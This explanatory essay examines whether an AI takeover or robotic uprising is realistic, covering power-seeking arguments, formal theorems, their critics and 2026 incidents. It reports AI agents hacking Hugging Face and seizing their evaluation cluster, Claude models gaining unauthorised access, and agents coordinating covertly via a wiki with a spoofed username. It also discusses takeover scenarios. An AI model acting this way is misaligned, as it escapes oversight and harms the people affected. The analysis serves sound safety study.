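# Is a robotic uprising a realistic threat, or a projection of human conflict onto machines?

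## What a robotic uprising would be, and what it would require

A robotic uprising is a revolt in which machines act together to take power from people by force. Novelists and film-makers have told that story for about a century, and for most of that time no machine could have attempted it. Researchers in AI safety, which studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, now debate whether capable AI systems could take control of human institutions, with or without robots. Some think this could happen within a few years. Critics answer that the prediction is based on guesswork, or that the people who fear a takeover are projecting human rivalries onto machines.

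### The dispute of September 2026

The argument reached a wide audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, mostly at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and for the last few months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the smartest humans. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...".

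Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing every human within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, meaning making it pursue what its makers and users intend, and was not clearly on track to find one. Scripps News carried a reply from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI: "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments."

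Coxon and Hubinger both worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train better successors faster than people can supervise. Coxon's deadline is around 2030, and Hubinger's is 2036. Coxon told CNN that the models of 2026 carry no risk of extinction, as International Business Times reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, and Hubinger called the risk from them low.

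The two camps still disagreed in late November. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke outside the company's San Francisco headquarters, where protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. He warned of highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Ten days earlier, at Stanford, he had said that he might have had more effect by staying and doing safety research, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who was speaking for himself, put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported the view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, under the headline *AI 'godfather'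 Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

### Models, agents and robots

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from a very large set of numbers. A training procedure, not a person, adjusts these numbers over a huge number of examples until the model's outputs come close to what its makers want. A language model takes in text and produces text. It runs only when someone sends it text, and it stops once it has returned an answer.

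An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions rather than a single answer. Developers usually build one by placing a model in a loop. The model receives a goal and a description of the situation, and it outputs an action, such as a command to run or a web page to open. An ordinary program carries out that action and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next action. The loop ends when the agent reaches its goal or runs out of time or money. A person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent can take fifty more steps based on a mistake before anyone checks. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* draws the same contrast, saying that an agent that can browse, run code and work with little supervision has many more chances to behave in ways its creators did not expect.

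A robot is a machine that senses its physical surroundings and moves things in them. It need not be an agent, since a welding arm in a car factory may repeat one fixed motion all day without pursuing any goal. An agent can also be software without a body, such as a program that pursues a goal by breaking into a company's network.

Most present arguments concern software that might direct robots, with good reason. The troubling behaviour of 2026 took place on computer networks, while robots have lagged. Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for bringing the Optimus robot to consumers, as Scripps News noted. Software also spreads more easily, because an operator can copy an agent onto any suitable computer, whereas each new robot needs a factory and parts. And whoever controls a robot's software controls the robot, so a revolt would not need thousands of machines to each reach the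 same decision. Christiano said in a Toronto lecture in November that more powerful AI could commandeer robots and other real-world infrastructure, as well as run cyberattacks and manipulation campaigns, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

Software could also act on the physical world through people. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, told CNN that he could easily imagine a much smarter and more strategic AI system tricking someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, considers this reasoning far too hasty. He pointed out that blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, yet the weapons are rare because laws and police control the materials. His point counts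 against any scenario that treats knowing how to make a weapon as most of the work, but it counts less against one in which an AI system could get people with legitimate access to do the work for it.

### Four outcomes that people call an uprising

People use "uprising" for at least four outcomes that differ in scale and cause. Of the examples below, only the break-in at Hugging Face has happened.

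| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local incident | AI systems do something harmful that nobody authorised, and people regain control | In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test hacked Hugging Face, another AI company |
| AI takeover | AI systems gain lasting control over human institutions against the will of the people in them | Agents seize a government's networks, and its officials can no longer shut them down |
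| Gradual disempowerment | People lose the ability to steer their own future by degrees, without any seizure of power | Firms and ministries hand over one decision after another until nobody can take them back |
| Extinction | Every human dies | AI systems cover the land with computers and power plants until nobody can live there |

In the strict sense, an uprising is a takeover in which many AI systems act together against people, by force or the threat of it. A single system that gained lasting control through fraud or blackmail would have carried out a takeover but not an uprising. Christiano defines a takeover by whether people could still reverse the result. In the lectures that Wiblin (2026) introduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano described AI systems that are in charge on Earth as humans are today. Anyone who tried to stop them, even a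 president, would be as ineffective as one private person trying to stop the US military.

Many routes to a takeover begin with misalignment, in which an AI system has or acts on goals that its makers and users did not intend, with or without malice. *How AI could put humanity at risk*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, illustrates this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an advanced AI asked to make as many paper clips as possible. It turns the Earth into paper-clip factories, and people die because they are in the way. Some incidents are also partly the fault of people. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company had switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards for testing, and badly configured test environments contributed to the result.

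According to Wiblin's summary of the lectures, the Hugging Face hack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, with the agents ending up in control of the computer cluster running their own evaluation. They did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome, and they showed no ambition to take over completely. The hack is therefore decent evidence of how a takeover attempt could proceed, but much weaker evidence that AI agents would aim for one. Whether people see it as a precursor to a takeover attempt or as a serious security failure will depend on whether they expect more capable systems to develop that aim.

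Disempowerment means that people lose the ability to steer their own future. A takeover would cause this suddenly, but it could also happen gradually, without any hostile system. The title of a Future of Life Institute podcast episode with the researcher David Duvenaud, *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover* (2025), describes this second possibility. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, is sceptical of the more dramatic scenarios and thinks a slow failure is the most likely. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* he described AI causing mass job losses, flooding public life with misinformation and fracturing politics until society can no longer support human life at any scale.

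Extinction and takeover can each occur without the other. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after it, but he would count the end of human self-determination as a disaster even if everyone lived. The Associated Press reported that many AI researchers see the danger in people, nations or groups using AI to wipe out their adversaries, which could kill enormous numbers of people without any AI system seeking control. Hubinger's figure is not directly comparable with Christiano's, partly because Hubinger's is for extinction within ten years and Christiano's is for a takeover within one year. Christiano has also said that no such number is based on a quantitative model, and that each is someone's subjective opinion.

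### The four questions

An uprising in the strict sense makes heavier demands than the other outcomes. Four questions follow from its definition:

1. Would AI systems have a motive to act against people?
2. Could many of them act together?
3. Could they do without people physically?
4. When could all three conditions hold at once?

The motive for an uprising need not resemble hatred or ambition. Cohen (2026) argues in *The loss of control of AI* that an agent trained to maximise its long-term reward has an incentive to secure complete control over that reward, and so to block human control, if it can confidently do so. The opposing view is that the drive to dominate is human and that people project it onto machines. If no AI system ever acquired such a motive, there would be no uprising, but gradual disempowerment would still be possible.

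Engineers can switch off one misbehaving agent, so a revolt would need many agents with compatible aims and some way to coordinate without people noticing in time. Agents have already cooperated on a small scale. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they solved tasks. One of them registered a near-copy of the administrator's username, with a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. However, these agents were cooperating on their assigned tasks, which does not show that they would share the aims needed for a revolt.

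Fiction usually skips one condition for an uprising, that the machines can survive without people. AI systems run in data centres, and people supply the electricity, spare parts and new chips. Walsh argues that the paper-clip story confuses intelligence with power, since even a superintelligence would face planning rules, lawsuits and protesters in front of the bulldozers. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the firmest believers in the danger, also stresses physical production. He told CNN that once robots can build the energy infrastructure and the factories that make more robots, people may silently have passed the point of no return. Before that point, AI systems that killed or drove off the people who maintain them would lose their own power supply, so a war of extermination would be self-defeating. They could still try to take control by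 paying or threatening those people.

The fourth question is about timing. The chance that three conditions all hold by a given date can't exceed the chance of the least likely one. With invented figures of 50% for a motive, 40% for coordination and 5% for physical independence, the chance of all three is at most 5%. Multiplying the figures gives 1%, but that is correct only if the conditions are statistically independent. They probably aren't, because a large jump in capability could make AI systems better at both coordinating and building robots in the same year. Most of the disagreement over dates is about how likely such a jump is.

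### Why "realistic" and "projection" can both be true

Projection means attributing one's own motives, or those of one's own kind, to another being. It explains where a belief comes from but doesn't show whether the belief is true. Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

A person whose whole idea of AI came from films about robot armies might have predicted in 2020 that AI agents would one day escape a test and attack a company. The fear would have come from stories about human war, but the prediction would have come true, though without the hostility in the films. Conversely, before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. That fear came from speculation about physics, not human conflict, and it was mistaken.

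The distinction helps sort the sceptics, who often make different objections. Some explain why people fear an uprising. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne told the Associated Press that doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and help the AI laboratories recruit. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls AI doom a story that the industry has imposed. Herbert Lin of Stanford University traces it to the seductive experience of programming a computer and seeing it come to life. All three could be right and an uprising could still be coming. Khlaaf and Xing attack the claim itself, objecting that nobody has set out a chain of physical steps that evidence could confirm or refute. That objection could be answered with better evidence, but not by explaining anyone's psychology.

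If the fear of a machine revolt is projection, people would feel it whether or not a revolt was likely, so we learn little about the threat from how many people feel it. Someone can recognize this projection and still worry about what machines do. Moody, for example, rejects the word "rogue" in his article as an unhelpful anthropomorphism (a description of machines as if they were people), but he still finds some of the agents' conduct worrying.

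The title question also leaves out the possibility that some of the conflict people see in language models got there through training. These models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about rivalry, betrayal and war. Projection is usually understood to happen in the observer's mind, so it wouldn't include conflict that the models had learned.

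## Why a machine without ambition might still seek power

The best-known argument that AI systems would try to take power is that money, computing power and time help with almost any project, so an agent that plans well has a reason to acquire them whatever its goal. Philosophers and AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. It doesn't depend on human rivalry, whether people imagine it in machines or machines pick it up from human writing. Stephen Omohundro put forward a version of the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom gave it its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

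### The paper clips and the coffee

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because doing so helps it achieve a final goal. Bostrom claimed that some instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists five that Bostrom identified, building on Omohundro: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources. All five are ways of gaining or keeping power, meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.

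In a 2003 thought experiment, Bostrom imagined a paper-clip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make more paper clips. That goal has nothing to do with power, but it gives the AI reasons to seek power. If engineers shut the AI down, it makes no more clips, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown. It also has a reason to stop them from changing its goal to minimising clips, because then there would be fewer. And it has a reason to acquire steel and factories, because they would let it make more. Bostrom chose a silly goal on purpose, and almost any other goal that left out human welfare would give an AI the same kinds of reasons.

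Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on, although nobody gave it a survival instinct. The example doesn't show how strong that reason is. If the robot also gives weight to its owner's instructions, an instruction to stop may always outweigh its reason to stay on. Much of the later dispute is about whether a machine that has such a reason would act on it at any cost.

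Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal. If so, a machine clever enough to take over the world wouldn't automatically notice that paper clips are not worth it. Carlsmith gives the example of a system programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent makes it better at losing, but doesn't lead it to try to win, or to reduce poverty, even once it has learned what people mean by "good". Still, as Carlsmith notes, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, intelligence and certain goals could be strongly correlated in practice, and AI developers don't choose goals at random.

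Not every bad goal leads an AI system to seek power. Carlsmith describes one that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, wrongly sends power only to one of two towns. This misalignment could be very harmful, but the system doesn't hack into extra computers to plan its deliveries or resist the engineers who come to correct it. A system that did those things would be a different sort of hazard because, unlike nuclear contamination, it would work against the people trying to contain it.

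Carlsmith thinks that harmless misalignment of the grid kind is possible even in very capable systems, because training might teach them never to consider plans that involve seizing power. But he thinks this would be hard to get right. The system would have to understand the world well enough to see that power would help, and plan carefully towards its faulty goal, yet never take that fact into account. Much simpler systems have already learned to acquire useful resources. When OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world, rewarding them only for hiding or finding, both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps there.

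### Carlsmith's six premises

Instrumental convergence alone does not show whether anyone will build such agents, or whether they would succeed. Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out the remaining steps and put a probability on each. His argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They understand, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining power over people would allow them to do. The labels in the table come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critique of the argument by the philosopher Thorstad.

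| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability if the premises above it hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: they have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
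| Power-Seeking: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, but in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He described the numbers as subjective and unstable, and showed that the product fell to about 1% with low but tolerable figures for each premise and rose to about 40% with high ones.

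The two 40% estimates lower the total most. On Alignment Difficulty, a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, though Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build one that would behave well in every physically possible situation. Developers can also limit a system's abilities, monitor it and test it before release. On Disempowerment, he pointed out that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of everyone losing control of everything. Governments and companies would have reason to respond to damage on that scale, just as countries cut back on nuclear power after its accidents.

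Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had assigned his own probabilities to the same premises before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he then corrected to about 4%. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will occur by 2070, which the commenter found far too confident. Carlsmith himself listed ways a long chain of premises can mislead. For instance, people are reluctant to assign very high probabilities, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, so the product is a lower bound.

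The table also shows how much the estimate depends on timing. If Possibility and Incentives both go up to 100%, because capable agents now look certain to arrive well before 2070 and companies are plainly eager to build them, the product rises from 5% to about 10%. Faster progress since 2021 could therefore double the estimate if the other figures stay the same. To reach the much higher numbers that some researchers now give, someone has to be more pessimistic than Carlsmith was about what the agents will be like or whether people could contain them.

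### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Carlsmith defended instrumental convergence informally. Another group tried to prove a version of it, and a small example shows the kind of reasoning they used. Suppose an agent can end up in one of four situations: switched off, in the library, in the workshop or in the garden. We don't know what it values, so we treat every ranking of the four as equally likely. There are 24 possible rankings, and "switched off" comes first in six of them. In the other 18, or three-quarters of the total, the agent has to stay on to get its favourite outcome. If there were a hundred situations and the agent was off in only one, that share would rise to 99 percent. The agent doesn't need to fear death for this to hold, because the result follows from there being more situations in which it is on than off.

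In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into theorems. They used a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In the model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, and its action in each state determines how likely it is to move to each state next. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

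They then needed a definition of power that didn't depend on any one goal. Theirs is, roughly, how well an agent could do from a given state on average, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state and R(s) is the reward for being in it, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and cannot change it. V\* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, and E takes the average over reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one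 has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With three states to choose from, its power would be 3/4.

The main theorems concern shuffled reward functions, in which the same numbers are assigned to different states. An agent in the four-situation example that gets 10 for being off and 3, 2 and 1 for the other three situations will switch itself off. But 18 of the 24 ways to assign those numbers give the 10 to a situation in which the agent is on. Turner and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds for many environments. If one action leads to a region that contains a copy of everything available in another region, then going to the larger region is optimal for at least half of the shuffles of any reward function. For agents that maximise their long-run average reward, the result covers shutdown, because a shutdown state is a dead end and other states usually are not.

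One of their illustrations uses Pac-Man with its normal rules but without its usual scoring. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on one final screen for ever, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other endings. So for most ways of assigning rewards to screens, the best policy avoids immediate death. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later strengthened the result for a toy environment from at least half of reward shuffles to at least three-quarters. They added that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die at once.

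Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, had suggested that fears of power-seeking AI come from treating machines as people. Turner and colleagues wrote partly in reply, and their proofs don't involve instincts or emotions. The tendency to seek power comes entirely from the layout of the environment, in which some choices lead to more places than others. The argument can therefore work without assuming human psychology. But the proofs rely on strong assumptions, so they don't show that any real machine has the tendency.

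The theorems assume an agent that always finds the best possible policy and can see the whole state of its world, and real systems rarely do either. They also assume an environment with a finite number of states and certain symmetries, which random irregularities can break. Most important, the claim about "most" reward functions assumes that every shuffle of the rewards is equally likely, whereas designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this, though they thought it might be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They expected their conclusions to carry over to less idealised systems, and Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. Their most alarming statement, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources to the detriment of everyone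 else, was a conjecture.

### How much power predicts

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looked for a version of the claim that would need fewer assumptions about rewards and environments. He pictured an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events, with final outcomes at the tips. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. An agent has more power in one position than in another if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

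Tarsney assumed that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it assigns each outcome a number and picks the lottery with the highest average. He also assumed almost complete ignorance about those numbers: no outcome is more likely than another to have a high one, nothing is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. Under these conditions, power is a convergent instrumental goal in a precise sense: if one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position widens the range of lotteries in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it. It would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

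With a little idealisation, survival counts as useful on this account. A living agent can choose to do nothing, which leads to the same possible outcomes, with the same probabilities, as being dead, and it also has other options. Free information is similar, since the agent can always ignore it and act as it would have without it.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent would choose. His proof holds for any number of outcomes, but an example with four shows why. In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three with a one-in-three chance each. In position B, it can raise any one outcome's chance to one in two, which leaves the other three with a one-in-six chance each.

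An agent that is easy to please might value three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. In A it can rule out the bad outcome and be sure of getting 1, while in B it can average at most 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, valuing one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, can expect only 1/3 in A but 1/2 in B. So A is the stronger position for an agent that mainly wants to avoid a disaster, and B is stronger for one that mainly wants a particular outcome. We can't usefully say which position gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

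The exception is power close to absolute. An agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would have almost nothing to gain from being in any other position, whatever it valued. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of reaching such a position, but rather little about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals are far from absolute power and pursuing power is risky. This makes the argument an awkward fit as a warning about present systems, because it is strongest for a machine that could already take over. Such a machine might be the first that anyone has been able to observe in that position.

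Tarsney adds that one agent can gain power without another losing it. He imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. They come into conflict when they want different toppings and won't give way. An AI system that gained power would therefore take it from people mainly where its goals conflicted with theirs, and his proofs don't cover whether they would conflict.

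Tarsney's agents, like those in the theorems, consistently maximise a single goal, but a trained AI system may not. It might instead run on a bundle of habits, each triggered by a different situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) reply in *Misalignment or misuse?* that habits survive training because they work, so some of them may well be habits of gaining power. They also expect very capable systems to be able to plan, because planning is such a flexible way to solve problems, and even an imperfectly consistent planner can see that power is useful. This seems a sound reply to anyone who thinks inconsistency makes a system safe, but it leaves open how often the system's other habits would interfere with its pursuit of power.

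### Thorstad and the bank robbery

Thorstad grants that power is useful. His objection is that people draw much too strong a conclusion from this, and he separates three claims that often travel together:

- **Goal Realization:** several things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
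- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom's definition combines the first two claims, and only the last would support Carlsmith's conclusion. Thorstad illustrates the difference with his own attitude to money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, so Goal Realization is true of him. Goal Pursuit is also true up to a point, since he very much hopes to receive his salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people go as far as robbery, and fewer still seek total and permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing.

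Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree with Thorstad about people, and find it plausible that many would take control of humanity if they could do so securely. Neither side offers a survey, and the results of one would be hard to interpret. A better response to Thorstad's example is that his restraint comes from his other values, and the worry is about agents that might lack them. The example shows that an agent with decent values can find power useful without seizing it, but not that AI systems will have decent values.

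Thorstad considers an informal argument that machines would seek power because they are misaligned. He points out that misalignment is a matter of degree. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about the harm of taking power away from people, or care so much about something else that enough of it would outweigh that harm.

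People who expect such extreme misalignment usually point to two ways training can go wrong. Developers may reward the wrong thing. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. A system may also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Russell imagines a superintelligent system making the same sort of error. Told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials.

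Thorstad replies that the real examples come from very simple systems and that none involves an error near the scale a catastrophe would require. He argues that language models understand instructions far too well to make the mistake Russell describes. He tested this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he called far from the best available. He asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

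This is good evidence that a modern system would not misread the request, but weaker evidence about what it would do. As Thorstad himself notes, a system that wanted to disempower people would gain little by announcing its plan. Questioning a chatbot tests what it knows about morality and what it has learned to write. As Carlsmith's chess example illustrates, learning what people mean by "good" need not change what a system pursues. Greater knowledge also did not keep OpenAI's agents from hacking Hugging Face in 2026, though that was far from an attempt to disempower anyone.

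Nate Sharadin, another philosophical critic, argues that extreme power is often no more useful for a goal than moderate power, and that trying to disempower humanity has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on the goal. An agent that wants to have fun tonight doesn't need extreme power, but one that wants to maximise pleasure, with no limit in space or time, can always use more. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build agents with open-ended goals, and they think a takeover would have few downsides for a sufficiently superior system. Their reply works if both expectations are correct, but Sharadin's objection stands if agents have bounded tasks or if a takeover attempt would probably fail.

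### Dreamland and the shuffled values

Thorstad has three objections to using the theorems to support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, even though the theorems don't rely on stories about tumours or tomatoes and so might seem to avoid these problems.

He points out that the theorems concern agents that avoid shutdown. That would matter a great deal if an agent were already trying to disempower humanity, because people could not simply turn it off, but it doesn't explain why an agent would try. An agent with more power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is just better able to achieve its goals, which could include helping humanity or saving the whales. This objection succeeds against the theorems taken alone. Still, an agent that resisted being turned off would already have taken a small amount of control from its operators, even if it only wanted to save whales.

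His next objection is a puzzle he calls Dreamland. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of slightly different states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent can move among them forever but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything available outside, and the same theorems now imply that most shuffles favour going in. Either the danger has a very easy fix, or a sensible agent would treat the sheep-counting states as one because they are so similar. But if the second answer is right, counting states is a poor guide to what agents do, and the case for shutdown avoidance relied on it.

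Dreamland is a serious problem for the theorems if people read them as forecasts, but less of a problem for the underlying idea. Tarsney's simplest definition of power depends on whether one position includes everything another offers, not on the number of states. An agent can usually stay awake and go to Dreamland later, but it can never come back, so staying awake still keeps more options open. An agent that expected to enjoy counting sheep would go anyway, just as an agent that valued being off would switch itself off.

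Thorstad's deepest objection is that we learn almost nothing about an agent by shuffling its values. The agent that gets 10 for being off will turn itself off, and the 18 shuffles in which it would have stayed on don't affect what it does. They would matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them instead. Thorstad gives the example of helping an old lady across the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would rob her, but he couldn't easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of shuffles in which he would harm her, but it doesn't make him more dangerous.

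The best answer to this objection is to accept it. Nobody should read the share of shuffles as the probability that a real system will seek power, and Turner and colleagues themselves warned that designers don't pick rewards blindly. But if most goals an agent could have would make shutdown unattractive, developers who want an agent that accepts shutdown must steer it towards one of the exceptions, and they need to know whether they have succeeded. Thorstad is confident that he wouldn't rob the old lady because he has known himself all his life and knows how humans are brought up. Developers have much less evidence about how a new AI system will behave.

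### Gallow's divergence

Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) challenges the claim at a more basic level. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't think that seeking power is one of them. Thorstad reports that Gallow puts three constraints on what we may assume about the desires of artificial agents, and finds that very few goals remain convergent under them. Predicting dangerous power-seeking requires further substantive assumptions about what the agents are like.

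One goal that does tend to survive is keeping options open, but Gallow argues that this need not be bad for people. Disempowering humanity might close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. And an agent that prefers to keep an option available doesn't necessarily want to make it as likely as possible, so it might not go to great lengths to secure it.

Gallow also warns against defining "power" in a way that makes it useful by definition, such as the ability to achieve one's ends without sacrifice. Tarsney concedes that his simplest results are elementary but denies that they are empty, because they imply that agents will sometimes give something up or take a risk to gain a stronger position. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that Gallow mostly studies single decisions, whereas they expect dangerous behaviour to unfold over a series of decisions,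 in which an early move can lead to a better choice later. Tarsney's decision trees describe such series, but his results about near-absolute power assume an agent that could plausibly get it, which is the kind of substantive assumption Gallow demands.

### The premise that carries the dispute

Almost everyone on both sides accepts Goal Realization, the claim that resources and continued operation would help agents with many different goals, and Tarsney has proved a modest version of it. They now disagree about Alignment Difficulty, the premise to which Carlsmith gave 40%. They dispute whether developers can, with ordinary effort, train highly capable agents that don't seek power in unintended ways, and whether developers could tell if they had failed.

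Thorstad's objections lead to this premise because he relies on training to instil values that outweigh the usefulness of power. Carlsmith was unsure about the premise for some of the same reasons. He thought that strong selection against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that testing would reveal many faults before release. A system might pretend to be better aligned than it is, but he considered this a fairly specific behaviour that developers would be looking for, and he was unsure how common it would be. Even without deception, developers might release a dangerous system because it was profitable and they overestimated how well they could control it, or because competition pushed them to take the risk. The theorems can't settle the matter because they don't cover how an agent acquires its goals.

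This one figure has a large effect on the total. If Alignment Difficulty had a probability of 10%, and everything else in Carlsmith's table stayed the same, the chance of catastrophe by 2070 would be 1.3%. At 90% it would be nearly 12%, and probably higher in reality, because if alignment were that hard, people would also struggle to correct agents that had started to seek power.

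## The case that the fear is a projection of human conflict

Many people who reject the takeover argument expect developers to have little trouble building agents that don't seek power. They think the desire for power is a human trait that a machine would have only if someone built it in. On this view, people who fear a machine revolt are projecting human conflict onto machines.

The view combines a historical claim, that stories about machine revolts grew out of conflicts between people, with a psychological claim, that machines would lack the motive to revolt. Even strong evidence for the historical claim would not settle the psychological one.

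### A revolt of workers

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* and is related to *robota*, the Czech word for the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. In the play, an island factory makes artificial workers from a substance that behaves like living tissue, and sells them by the thousand. Domin, the manager, explains that the best worker is the cheapest one, so the inventor left out everything that doesn't help with work, such as feeling happy or playing the piano. When a visitor, Helena Glory, says that her town council engaged robots to sweep the streets, Domin corrects "engaged" to "bought". Ten years later the robots revolt and kill everyone on Earth except Alquist, the company's builder, whom they spare because he is a worker.

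The play is hard to read as anything but a story about labour. Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil* calls it an allegory in which the robots stand for the world's downtrodden working class, and complains that people have mistaken it for a forecast ever since.

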